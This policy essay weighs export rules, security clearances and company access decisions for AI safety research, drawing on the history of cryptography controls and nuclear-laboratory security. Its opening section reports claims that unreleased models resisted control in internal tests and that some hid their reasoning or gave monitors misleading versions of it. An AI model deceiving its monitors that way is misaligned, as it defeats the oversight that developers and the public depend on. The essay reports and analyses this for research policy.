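Access rules matter most when a company doesn't release its strongest models. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and which the company had no plans to release. By November the gap had apparently widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

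The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Most of this comes from unnamed people, and outsiders can't measure the size of the gap. But Anthropic did not dispute the general worry, and its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

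If a fault appears in a public model, thousands of people can notice it, and those with a similar downloadable model can look for the cause. If it appears only in an unreleased model, the company's staff and a few invited evaluators have to both notice it and find the cause. Suppose 40 people at a lab can study such a model's internals, and 35 percent of them are foreign persons. A ban on foreign persons working on the model would remove 14 people, and university researchers couldn't replace them because the lab doesn't give them access to the model either.

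The harm might be smaller than the number suggests, since a lab can move other staff onto urgent work, as Anthropic presumably did in June. It might also be larger, because interpretability is a small field and the 14 could include the only person who understands a particular tool.

Open models also can't fully replace internal ones for foreign researchers. They are adequate for studying faults that models of very different strength share, such as emergent misalignment, but not faults that appear only once a model is skilled enough to deceive its monitors. Researchers can imitate such a model by training a weaker one to deceive, though the imitation is likely to be easier to catch.

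### What each gate would stop, slow or leave alone

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of work. "Export rules" means the ordinary licensing rules as officials enforced them in late 2026, and "export order" means an order like the June letter, before Commerce made exceptions.

| Safety work | Export rules | Export order | Clearances | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on downloadable models | Leave alone | Leaves alone | Leave alone | Leaves alone |
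| Querying a released closed model | Mostly leave alone | Stops foreign persons, and perhaps everyone | Leave alone | Mostly leaves alone |
| Outside tests of behaviour before release | Mostly leave alone | Stops foreign teams | Leave alone | Stops any team the company doesn't invite |
| Interpretability on a closed model | Slow some foreign staff | Stops foreign staff | Leave alone | Stops most outsiders |
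| Changing how a frontier model is trained | Slow some foreign staff | Stops foreign staff | Leave alone | Stops nearly all outsiders |
| Tests for weapons capabilities | Stop some foreign testers, slow others | Stops foreign testers | Stop uncleared people when the test is classified | Stops most outsiders |
| Review of a company's evidence on risk | Mostly leave alone | Mostly leaves alone | Leave alone | Decides who sees it and what they may publish |

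"Stops" in the export order column means that work stops until BIS grants a licence. At BIS's average pace in 2025, getting one would take longer than most pre-release tests.

Outside researchers' access to a frontier model depends on the company's choice far more than on anything else. The company decides whether an academic of any nationality can study the model's internals at all, and a company's decision kept a British government institute from testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. Relaxing the deemed export rule would do little for outside researchers.

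Ordinary export rules probably restrict a modest amount of the safety work done by company staff, mostly weapons testing and projects that use controlled code. An export order would restrict much more. If safety teams resemble the wider field, and if half to three quarters of CSET's group have a status that exempts them, the order would bar between a sixth and a third of a lab's US-based safety researchers from working on the covered model, along with nearly everyone in its foreign offices. Clearance requirements exclude the fewest people overall, but they keep almost all non-citizens and most citizens from working on a classified nuclear test.

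## What cryptography shows

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and checking who sent them, has a much longer history of such restrictions than AI. From the 1970s to 2000, American officials used secrecy orders, reviews of papers and export law to try to control who could share it. Their controls on research were mild and mostly short-lived, so they are weak evidence of what strict controls would have done. Their controls on products lasted longer and did clearer damage.

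### The letter and the secrecy orders

Until the 1970s the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had most of the country's advanced cryptography to itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. They had used no classified material, but according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded their technique as classified.

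In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society, to warn that publishing articles on encryption might violate the ITAR. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the NSA's director denied trying to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

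Stanford's lawyer thought the talks were legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him if he was prosecuted, but couldn't go to jail for him. Hellman's two students, who would normally have presented their own papers, stood on the stage while he spoke for them. The government took no action, so the letter didn't keep any of the group's results from the audience. But the letter led the two most junior researchers to give up their talks, and a student on a visa would have had even more to lose.

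Six months after the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there, the Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret from everyone except federal agents. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The order included no reasons, no end date and no information about how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

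Such secrecy becomes awkward when the inventors are foreign. In 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order covering a method of proving one's identity that three Israeli researchers had invented in Israel and already presented at conferences. Officials soon withdrew the order.

### Voluntary review

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. It reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science. In 1980 it warned that publishing results from two of the proposed projects could seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both anyway, but asked one of the researchers, Leonard Adleman, to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

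The reviewers had already failed to recognise the most important proposal, which came from Ronald Rivest of MIT. They approved his grant, and he used it to help develop RSA, one of the first practical public-key systems. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". If the NSA's code-breakers couldn't tell which project would be important, a licensing officer would probably struggle to do so with AI safety research.

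The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first tried and failed to get Congress to pass a law restricting cryptographic research. The American Council on Education then formed a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included the NSA's general counsel. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints, but the group proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency.

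From about 1981, authors could send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency was to explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and was free to ignore the result. Davida cast the only vote against this voluntary scheme, partly because he feared it would become compulsory.

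By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the agency had asked for only a few changes by then and that the review scheme seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect on research. Inman recalled that the scheme lasted a decade before it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The council described it as still in effect in 1996, so it may have formally remained in place after most authors stopped using it.

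This is a good record for light review, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The field had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the subject. Even so, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would one day slip through, and a voluntary scheme could not have stopped an author determined to publish one.

### Code as a munition

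Export controls on encryption products were much stricter. In the mid-1990s most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the Munitions List, alongside missiles and tanks. A 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion possibilities, so a computer that tries a billion keys a second needs at most about 18 minutes to find it. The same computer might need more than two years for a 56-bit key. American companies therefore often sold a strong version of their software at home and a deliberately weak "export" version abroad.

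Three people challenged these rules in court.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing source code printed in it. The department allowed the book but classed the disk as a munition. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. He held that the courts couldn't review that classification. He also held that the control was lawful even if code was speech, because it was aimed at the use of encryption abroad and not at Karn's ideas.

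Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A judge in California held that source code is speech and that requiring him to get a licence first was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one, mainly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and authors had no prompt way to challenge them in court. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

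Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, complained that the export rules kept him from admitting foreign students to his course on computers and the law. He also wanted to post encryption programs online. A district judge ruled against him because code is mostly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

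These cases put pressure on the government, but no final judgment struck down the encryption controls. Campaigners nonetheless often remember the cases as the victory that freed encryption.

Business pressure probably mattered at least as much, since foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies couldn't export. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. In January 2000 the department let companies export most encryption products after a technical review, and let anyone post source code for free use if they notified the government. Another rule that October (Federal Register, 2000) extended the source code permission to free compiled programs.

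### The exception for employees

The current encryption rules are lenient toward foreign staff. BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025, lets an American company share controlled encryption items with foreign employees, individual contractors and interns without first applying to the government, as long as the items are for the company's internal use. Internal use includes developing new products.

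The main exclusion is for nationals of a few countries under the heaviest sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea. Chinese nationals qualify, which is unusual for a licence exception. The exception also appears to cover code-breaking tools. According to BIS's *When a license is required*, such technology needs a licence for customers outside a group of partner countries. A company could therefore show Jun a code-breaking method in San Francisco that it could not send to a firm in Beijing without a licence.

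As a model for AI, this exception has one clear advantage over the 2025 weights rule, which exempted only "permanent regular employees". The encryption exception would cover many safety fellows and a visiting doctoral student whom the company took on as an intern. A METR evaluator would be a harder case, since she works for a separate organisation and her review may not count as the company's internal use. The exception would not help testers from the UK AI Security Institute.

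Copying the encryption rule unchanged for AI would be risky. An employee who leaks the weights of an unreleased model gives outsiders something they can't download, whereas leaking a company's encryption code usually gives away little because anyone can download excellent encryption for free. An AI version could let foreign staff run, inspect and retrain a model on the company's servers without a licence, but require one to take a copy. It could also require an annual report, like the general licence that BIS created in 2024 for some new technologies.

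Such an exception would protect staff better from the effects of a new technology listing than from an order like the one in June 2026. BIS can suspend a licence exception without notice.

### What secrecy bought

Knowing how long a discovery stays secret helps us judge whether secrecy protects anything. Later disclosures show how long for a few ideas, including three from GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency.

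| Idea | Known in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The system now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

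GCHQ is not known to have used its three discoveries before the Americans published theirs, and it didn't acknowledge them until 1997. By then the published versions were protecting payments on the internet. The people who most needed public-key cryptography were building commercial computer networks, and they had no way of knowing it existed until the Americans published. GCHQ's secrecy doesn't seem to have harmed the public much, but only because outsiders found the same ideas within a few years.

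The last row is the best evidence for the other side. In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and business. Some of the changes it suggested appear to have strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis. The agency thus protected users from an attack without revealing it, and the attack stayed secret for 16 years. However, the NSA also pressed for a shorter key of 48 bits, and IBM, which had started from 64, settled with it on 56. By 1998 a civil-liberties group could find a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost about $250,000.

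These four ideas may make secrecy look weaker than it is, because the table can include only secrets that somebody else eventually found. Any discovery that no outsider has matched would still be secret and so missing from the table.

According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA worked to delay the spread of cryptography in communications networks until the mid-1990s, and then began helping to secure those networks. The delay may have helped the agency learn a great deal by letting it read foreign messages for several more years, but those messages are classified, so outsiders can't check the benefit.

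Inman's recollections weaken the claim somewhat. He had expected foreign governments to adopt strong encryption quickly after 1977, but they didn't, so publication did less damage than he had feared. Export controls may have caused part of the delay, but Inman attributed it to a lack of demand. He said that if he could make the decision again, he would ask how soon strong encryption could be ready to protect companies. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example of the harm weak commercial security can do.

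The FREAK attack made the harm from export-grade encryption clearer in 2015, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing it. More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the old, weak ciphers, including the NSA's public website. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message to request the export version. The website then sent back a weak 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. Researchers could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing, then read or alter the traffic.

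Logjam, found two months later, was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Many servers relied on the same few prime numbers, so after a week of computation on one prime, researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute. No large criminal attack through either flaw is publicly known, but a rule meant to weaken foreigners' security had also left Americans exposed.

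FREAK and Logjam are evidence against forcing companies to make weak products, but they are not direct evidence against vetting researchers, although people often use them that way. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced the old standard in 2001, is a better example for that purpose. The government held an open competition, let cryptographers everywhere attack the entries, and chose a design by two Belgians. The NSA later approved it for top-secret information. A citizens-only competition would have excluded the winners and many of the people who tested their work.

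### The findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

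The companies had recently published other attacks in full. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of AES. Neither result affected a system in use. On November 30 Anthropic published further results on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, judged that the new attack would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten deployed systems. How much the companies published therefore depended on the likely harm, a more sensible test than the researcher's nationality.

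Withholding details causes problems even when it is justified. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of detail led people online to fear that banking and much of the internet were about to become vulnerable. Outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and a company with limited staff can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

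The NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. The agency also wants a first look at significant findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at its request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likens the effort to a secret regulatory regime.

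A clearance rule would largely undo the employee exception for this kind of work. A Chinese cryptographer at an American lab can probably use the company's code-breaking tools without a licence under the export rules, but a clearance rule would stop her. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from their own results under such a rule. The 1987 order raised the same problem, but it concerned one invention and officials quickly dropped it.

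Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, because other countries can find the same mathematics. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The gaps of two to sixteen years in the table date from a time when far fewer people were looking for such results and machines were not yet used to find them.

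### Ideas and weights

Safety findings resemble cryptographic papers. A method for detecting deception, for example, fits in a few pages, other researchers can rediscover it, and it becomes more trustworthy when strangers try to break it. Restricting who may discuss such a method would probably hold back defenders more than attackers. A new way to remove a model's safeguards is more like the December findings, and there is a good case for telling the developer first and publishing after a fix. The fix may come sooner than in cryptography, because Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards on its own servers in under three weeks, while replacing a cipher means changing software worldwide.

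Unlike an idea, a particular set of model weights can't be rediscovered by thinking about the problem. A rival has to steal the weights or spend heavily to train a comparable model, so keeping copies out of the wrong hands can protect a model for as long as it stays ahead. A monopoly over a file on a guarded server is easier to keep than one over mathematics, even if Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, is right that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

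The court cases also apply poorly to weights. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers read it to learn from one another. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, although a lawyer could argue that interpretability researchers are beginning to. The same reasoning would protect a researcher's paper and probe code much more securely.

The comparison is least helpful on outside scrutiny. Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even when everything except the key is public, so anyone can test a cipher without its users giving up their keys. An interpretability researcher can't examine a closed model without access to its weights, which the company needs to protect. Open publication was enough to bring thousands of outsiders into cryptography, but someone still has to decide which researchers get access to a closed model.

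## What nuclear research shows

Nuclear weapons laboratories have screened researchers since the 1940s. They are a closer parallel to AI companies than academic cryptography is, because both do their most important work at guarded sites that hold something worth stealing. The laboratories have admitted spies and turned away loyal scientists. In the 1990s, American laboratories began working with physicists from Russia, the country their weapons were meant to deter.

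### The silence on fission

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, asked colleagues in America and France to stop publishing on the subject. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, trace the tension between nuclear science and secrecy back to Szilard's debate with Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who thought a bomb unlikely. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and then the Americans did too.

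A second attempt in 1940 went better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. The arrangement was voluntary, like the NSA's later review of cryptography papers, and it restricted papers rather than people.

Withholding fission research from publication may have slowed the German bomb project. Fermi and Szilard did not publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project also lacked money and priority. But a halt in publication can also alert other countries to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped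 printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

### Émigrés and spies in the Manhattan Project

The wartime atomic bomb project relied heavily on foreigners, some of whom would have failed an ordinary security check. In Britain, officials kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany, off secret radar work. The two men worked on fission instead, and in March 1940 they calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was too low, but it led the British government to take the idea seriously.

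In a report that same year, U.S. Army intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. It called Fermi a Fascist, although he had left Italy because its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Officials employed both men anyway. Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when his team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own task required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, insisted that its scientists discuss problems with one another and held a weekly meeting for this. They lived behind a fence and under censorship, but could talk fairly freely inside the fence.

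At other sites, secrecy made the work dangerous. According to Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were handling solutions in ways that could eventually have set off a chain reaction. Nobody had told them that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the process worked, and the Army let him explain it.

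Free discussion also helped spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. British security officers had a German police report that he was a communist, but gave it little weight because it came from the Nazis. They cleared him for bomb research in 1941, and he began passing secrets to Moscow that year. When Fuchs joined the British team in America in 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and confessed only in 1950, after American code-breakers had read old Soviet messages.

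A rule against foreigners would have kept Fuchs out, but not Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. He had no record that would have worried an investigator, and within a year he volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. The same decoded messages identified Hall, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because using the messages in court would have revealed that American code-breakers could read them. Two other known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were also born in New York.

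The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design in August 1949. Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, later told American visitors that his team had copied it because they knew it would work and their lives were at stake, as Siegfried Hecker recalls in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), a round table of American participants. Copying is usually estimated to have saved a year or two.

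Wartime security caught some people, mostly by watching what they did. After Army agents saw Clarence Hiskey, an American chemist on the Manhattan Project, meeting a Soviet intelligence officer, the Army called him up as a reservist and sent him to the far north. But watching people also led to mistakes. Martin Kamen, who had helped discover carbon-14, lost his job at Berkeley after agents saw him at dinner with Soviet consular officials, though nobody ever showed that he was a spy.

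### Secret from the moment of discovery

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy permanent. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to mark it as classified, and stays secret until officials release it. The government interprets this rule as covering information worked out by private citizens as well as by government employees.

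An AI company's own tests usually stay unclassified, but nuclear work is an exception. If a model combined public facts into a workable weapon design, the company might be holding Restricted Data even though no official had seen the answer.

In 1979 the government tried to enforce this idea against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. No higher court has ruled on whether the government can control what a private person works out independently.

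The 1946 act also required an FBI investigation of the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would see Restricted Data. And it cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb under secret wartime agreements that most members of Congress knew nothing about. Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The law made an ally repeat expensive work, but didn't stop it getting the bomb. The law also came too late to stop Fuchs, who returned to Britain to lead theoretical physics at its atomic research centre. His arrest in 1950 set back talks on renewing cooperation, which the two countries fully restored only in 1958.

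Oppenheimer's case shows how much a clearance decision can depend on the political climate. In 1943 Groves ordered that he be cleared despite his communist friends and relatives, because the project needed him. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, citing many of the same facts and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb.

At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer used secret documents that Oppenheimer's own lawyers couldn't see, and the FBI had listened to his conversations with them. A three-member board found him loyal and discreet, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, the day before the clearance would have expired. In 2022 the Energy Secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

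Historians have found no convincing evidence that Oppenheimer gave secrets to the Soviet Union, so his security hearing probably didn't expose a spy. The government lost one of its best-informed advisers, and other scientists learned that unwelcome technical advice could be used against them. That is an awkward precedent for safety research, because the job includes telling an employer or a government that a project is dangerous.

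### The crackdown at the weapons laboratories

Security became a political crisis again in 1999. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that the Energy Department's poor security had let China obtain classified information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. Baker and Hamilton write that a presidential advisory board found that the department's security had already been the subject of about 115 reports and investigations in the previous 20 years.

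Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos, of spying. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, but never with spying. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised for how the government had held him.

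Lee had broken important rules by copying weapons codes onto an unsecured network and portable tapes. Investigators didn't notice much of the copying until years later, even though some of them already suspected him of passing secrets to China. He was a citizen with a clearance, so neither a clearance requirement nor a ban on foreigners would have prevented the copying. A system that flagged large transfers of classified files might have prevented it.

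The Energy Department appointed a "security czar", expanded counterintelligence and required polygraph tests for key staff, although when spies are rare, most of the people such tests flag are innocent. Congress suspended most visits to the weapons laboratories by citizens of countries it considered sensitive until officials certified new safeguards.

In May 2000, Los Alamos staff noticed that two computer hard drives were missing. The drives belonged to an emergency team that disarms nuclear devices, and they held information that could help someone design one. Staff had eight hours to report the loss but took more than three weeks. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on June 16, having been missing for at least six weeks and possibly five months. Former senator Baker and former congressman Hamilton reviewed the incident but couldn't establish what had happened to the drives.

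Baker and Hamilton concluded that the Lee case, the search for the drives and a recent wildfire had together "devastated morale and productivity". Some employees had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. Others couldn't run programs they needed because security rules didn't let them leave the computer long enough to use the bathroom.

The evidence for these findings is weaker than their wording suggests. Baker and Hamilton gave no figures for output or resignations, and the employ
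comments they published came from two round tables held on one day. One employee said that the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more people were turning down jobs at Los Alamos, but attributed the exodus from the main computer-science group to better pay elsewhere. The fire had also burned more than 400 homes that May, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of security.

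The review is more convincing about the harm to security itself. Under a "zero tolerance" policy, staff feared that reporting a mistake could lead to prosecution. One employee said officials had encouraged people to report violations and then punished them when the number rose. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the policy so that staff could report problems without undue reprisals. An AI company that wants its researchers to admit mishandling a model faces the same problem.

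Not all the scientists wanted looser rules. One complained that background investigations had got worse, and wanted people with the lower "L" clearance out of the building so that everyone there could speak freely. This resembled Oppenheimer's 1943 arrangement of strict checks at the fence and open discussion inside.

### The Hamre commission

A second review, by the 19-member Commission on Science and Security in 2002, looked beyond the weapons laboratories. It found that the Energy Department's policies were putting both good science and sound security at risk. The commission's chairman, John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, said that the two "are not mutually exclusive objectives", according to UPI (2002).

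In *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology), Hamre writes that the department had a few "islands" of sensitive work in an "ocean" of open science but had applied many of its new measures to all of it. Laboratories that did no classified work therefore faced rules written in response to Los Alamos. Hamre also found that staff were cutting back on foreign collaboration because they didn't know which conversations counted as deemed exports.

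In the only figure Hamre gives for foreign researchers, foreign students rose from 16 percent of total staff at the unclassified laboratories in 1996 to 19 percent in 2000. That doesn't rule out harm from the crackdown, which had barely begun by 2000, and students who stay may still lose access to projects or colleagues. The commission found that the department had no way to weigh security spending against the science it displaced, which may be why nobody could give a better number.

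The commission wanted one person, the laboratory's director, to answer for both science and security. It recommended using polygraphs mainly to investigate particular suspicions and only sparingly to screen staff. It proposed that laboratories keep good records of unclassified visits by foreigners but let directors decide how much advance screening was necessary. It also wanted counterintelligence officers to have access to information about foreigners at the open laboratories. Overall, it asked for more security in some places and less in others. The Energy Department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

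### Working with the Russians

While Congress worried about foreign visitors at Los Alamos, the laboratory's scientists were already working with Russians who had designed Soviet bombs. The partnership began with arms control. In 1988, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure the power, or yield, of nuclear explosions. To find the yield, they ran a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed the shock wave as it crushed the cable. The negotiators also worked out "anti-intrusiveness devices", apparently to keep the visitors' equipment from picking up anything else about the weapon.

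The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 made cooperation urgent. The danger involved thousands of weapons, material for tens of thousands more, and tens of thousands of experts, according to *Doomed to Cooperate*, Bunn's (2016) review of a book that Hecker edited. Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, proposed asking the Russians how to keep their scientists at home. In February 1992 he visited Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first bomb.

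The two sides drew up proposals ranging from basic physics to weapons safety. US Energy Secretary James Watkins approved the physics proposals almost at once but sent the rest through a slower review by several agencies. That May a Russian physicist, Alexander Pavlovskii, handed Steve Younger of Los Alamos a list of possible projects and asked for comments by morning. Younger crossed out large sections because some topics were sensitive and others were classified. A month later the two laboratories agreed on six topics in pulsed power, the study of very strong bursts of electricity, and promised experiments on two of them.

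| Joint work | What they shared | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Test measurements, 1988 | The power of each explosion | How the bomb worked |
| Physics, from 1992 | Generators, instruments and results | The weapons topics that Younger crossed out |
| Warhead safety, from 1993 | Accident response, ageing explosives, staff reliability | Classified weapon designs |
| Control of nuclear material, from 1994 | Detectors, accounting software, ways to find weak points | Weapon designs and some of the most sensitive rooms |

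Staff sometimes physically enforced the limits on access. When the Americans went to see a generator in a high-security part of Arzamas-16 in 1993, large technicians surrounded them and bumped into anyone who strayed from the generator.

Officials on both sides had reason to be suspicious. Some Americans feared their colleagues would give away secrets, or that the Russians were spies. Max Fowler of Los Alamos, who became friends with Pavlovskii in the 1980s, said each had been trying to get information from the other. The Americans seem to have gained more from the exchange in some fields. Los Alamos had spent nearly $300,000 in the early 1980s copying one of Pavlovskii's generators, and in 1992 it agreed to buy five for $100,000.

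### From physics to locks

The physics mattered for safety because it built enough trust for the Russians to discuss a more embarrassing subject, the security of their plutonium. They had relied on fences, closed borders and fear of punishment to protect it. They also had extensive paper records, but nobody used them to check how much plutonium there was. Plants put surplus material aside in case they later fell short, and sometimes lost track of it. When Hecker asked in 1992 how they would confirm within hours that no plutonium was missing, nobody answered. Two years later he asked Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, how he knew that workers weren't carrying plutonium out in their lunchboxes, and Belugin finally said it was a problem.

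Formal talks between the governments had made little progress since 1992. In the spring of 1994 the laboratories got approval for a joint programme after a weekend of telephone calls, and signed the first contracts about six weeks later. By January 1995 they had a working demonstration at Arzamas-16, in which central computers raised an alarm if someone moved material without permission. Half the equipment was American and half was Russian. The Russians were also preparing to make their own equipment for the most sensitive places, so they could adopt the method without showing those places to Americans.

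Work on warhead safety required a finer distinction between what could be shared and what had to stay secret. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article by Hecker and Paul White in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reposted by Stanford's CISAC, describes four meetings in 1993 and 1994 on "sensitive but unclassified" subjects. A formal agreement followed, and the two sides completed more than 100 projects over the next decade. In one, the Americans explained how an ordinary industrial solvent could remove explosives stuck to the metal parts of a warhead, which made dismantling a weapon safer without revealing how to design one.

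The American laboratories had a stricter label for their physics. *20 Years of US/Russian Laboratory Cooperation in Science and Technology 1992-2012* (Reinovsky, Schilling and colleagues, 2012) describes it as "unclassified, non-sensitive". So officials let slightly more dangerous information cross the border when the purpose was safety. Hamre's commission thought "sensitive unclassified" information had no usable definition inside the Energy Department. The label probably worked better in the exchanges because people were deciding on particular topics for a known group of recipients.

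In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) says that the cooperation compromised neither side's national security information, that nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon, and that little material or expertise leaked. He led much of the work, and his account could not include leaks that nobody detected. Russian guards, other American aid and Russia's economic recovery may also have helped prevent theft and leaks. But the laboratories installed working safeguards, and the Russians wrote new rules on weapons safety and emergency response after the exchanges.

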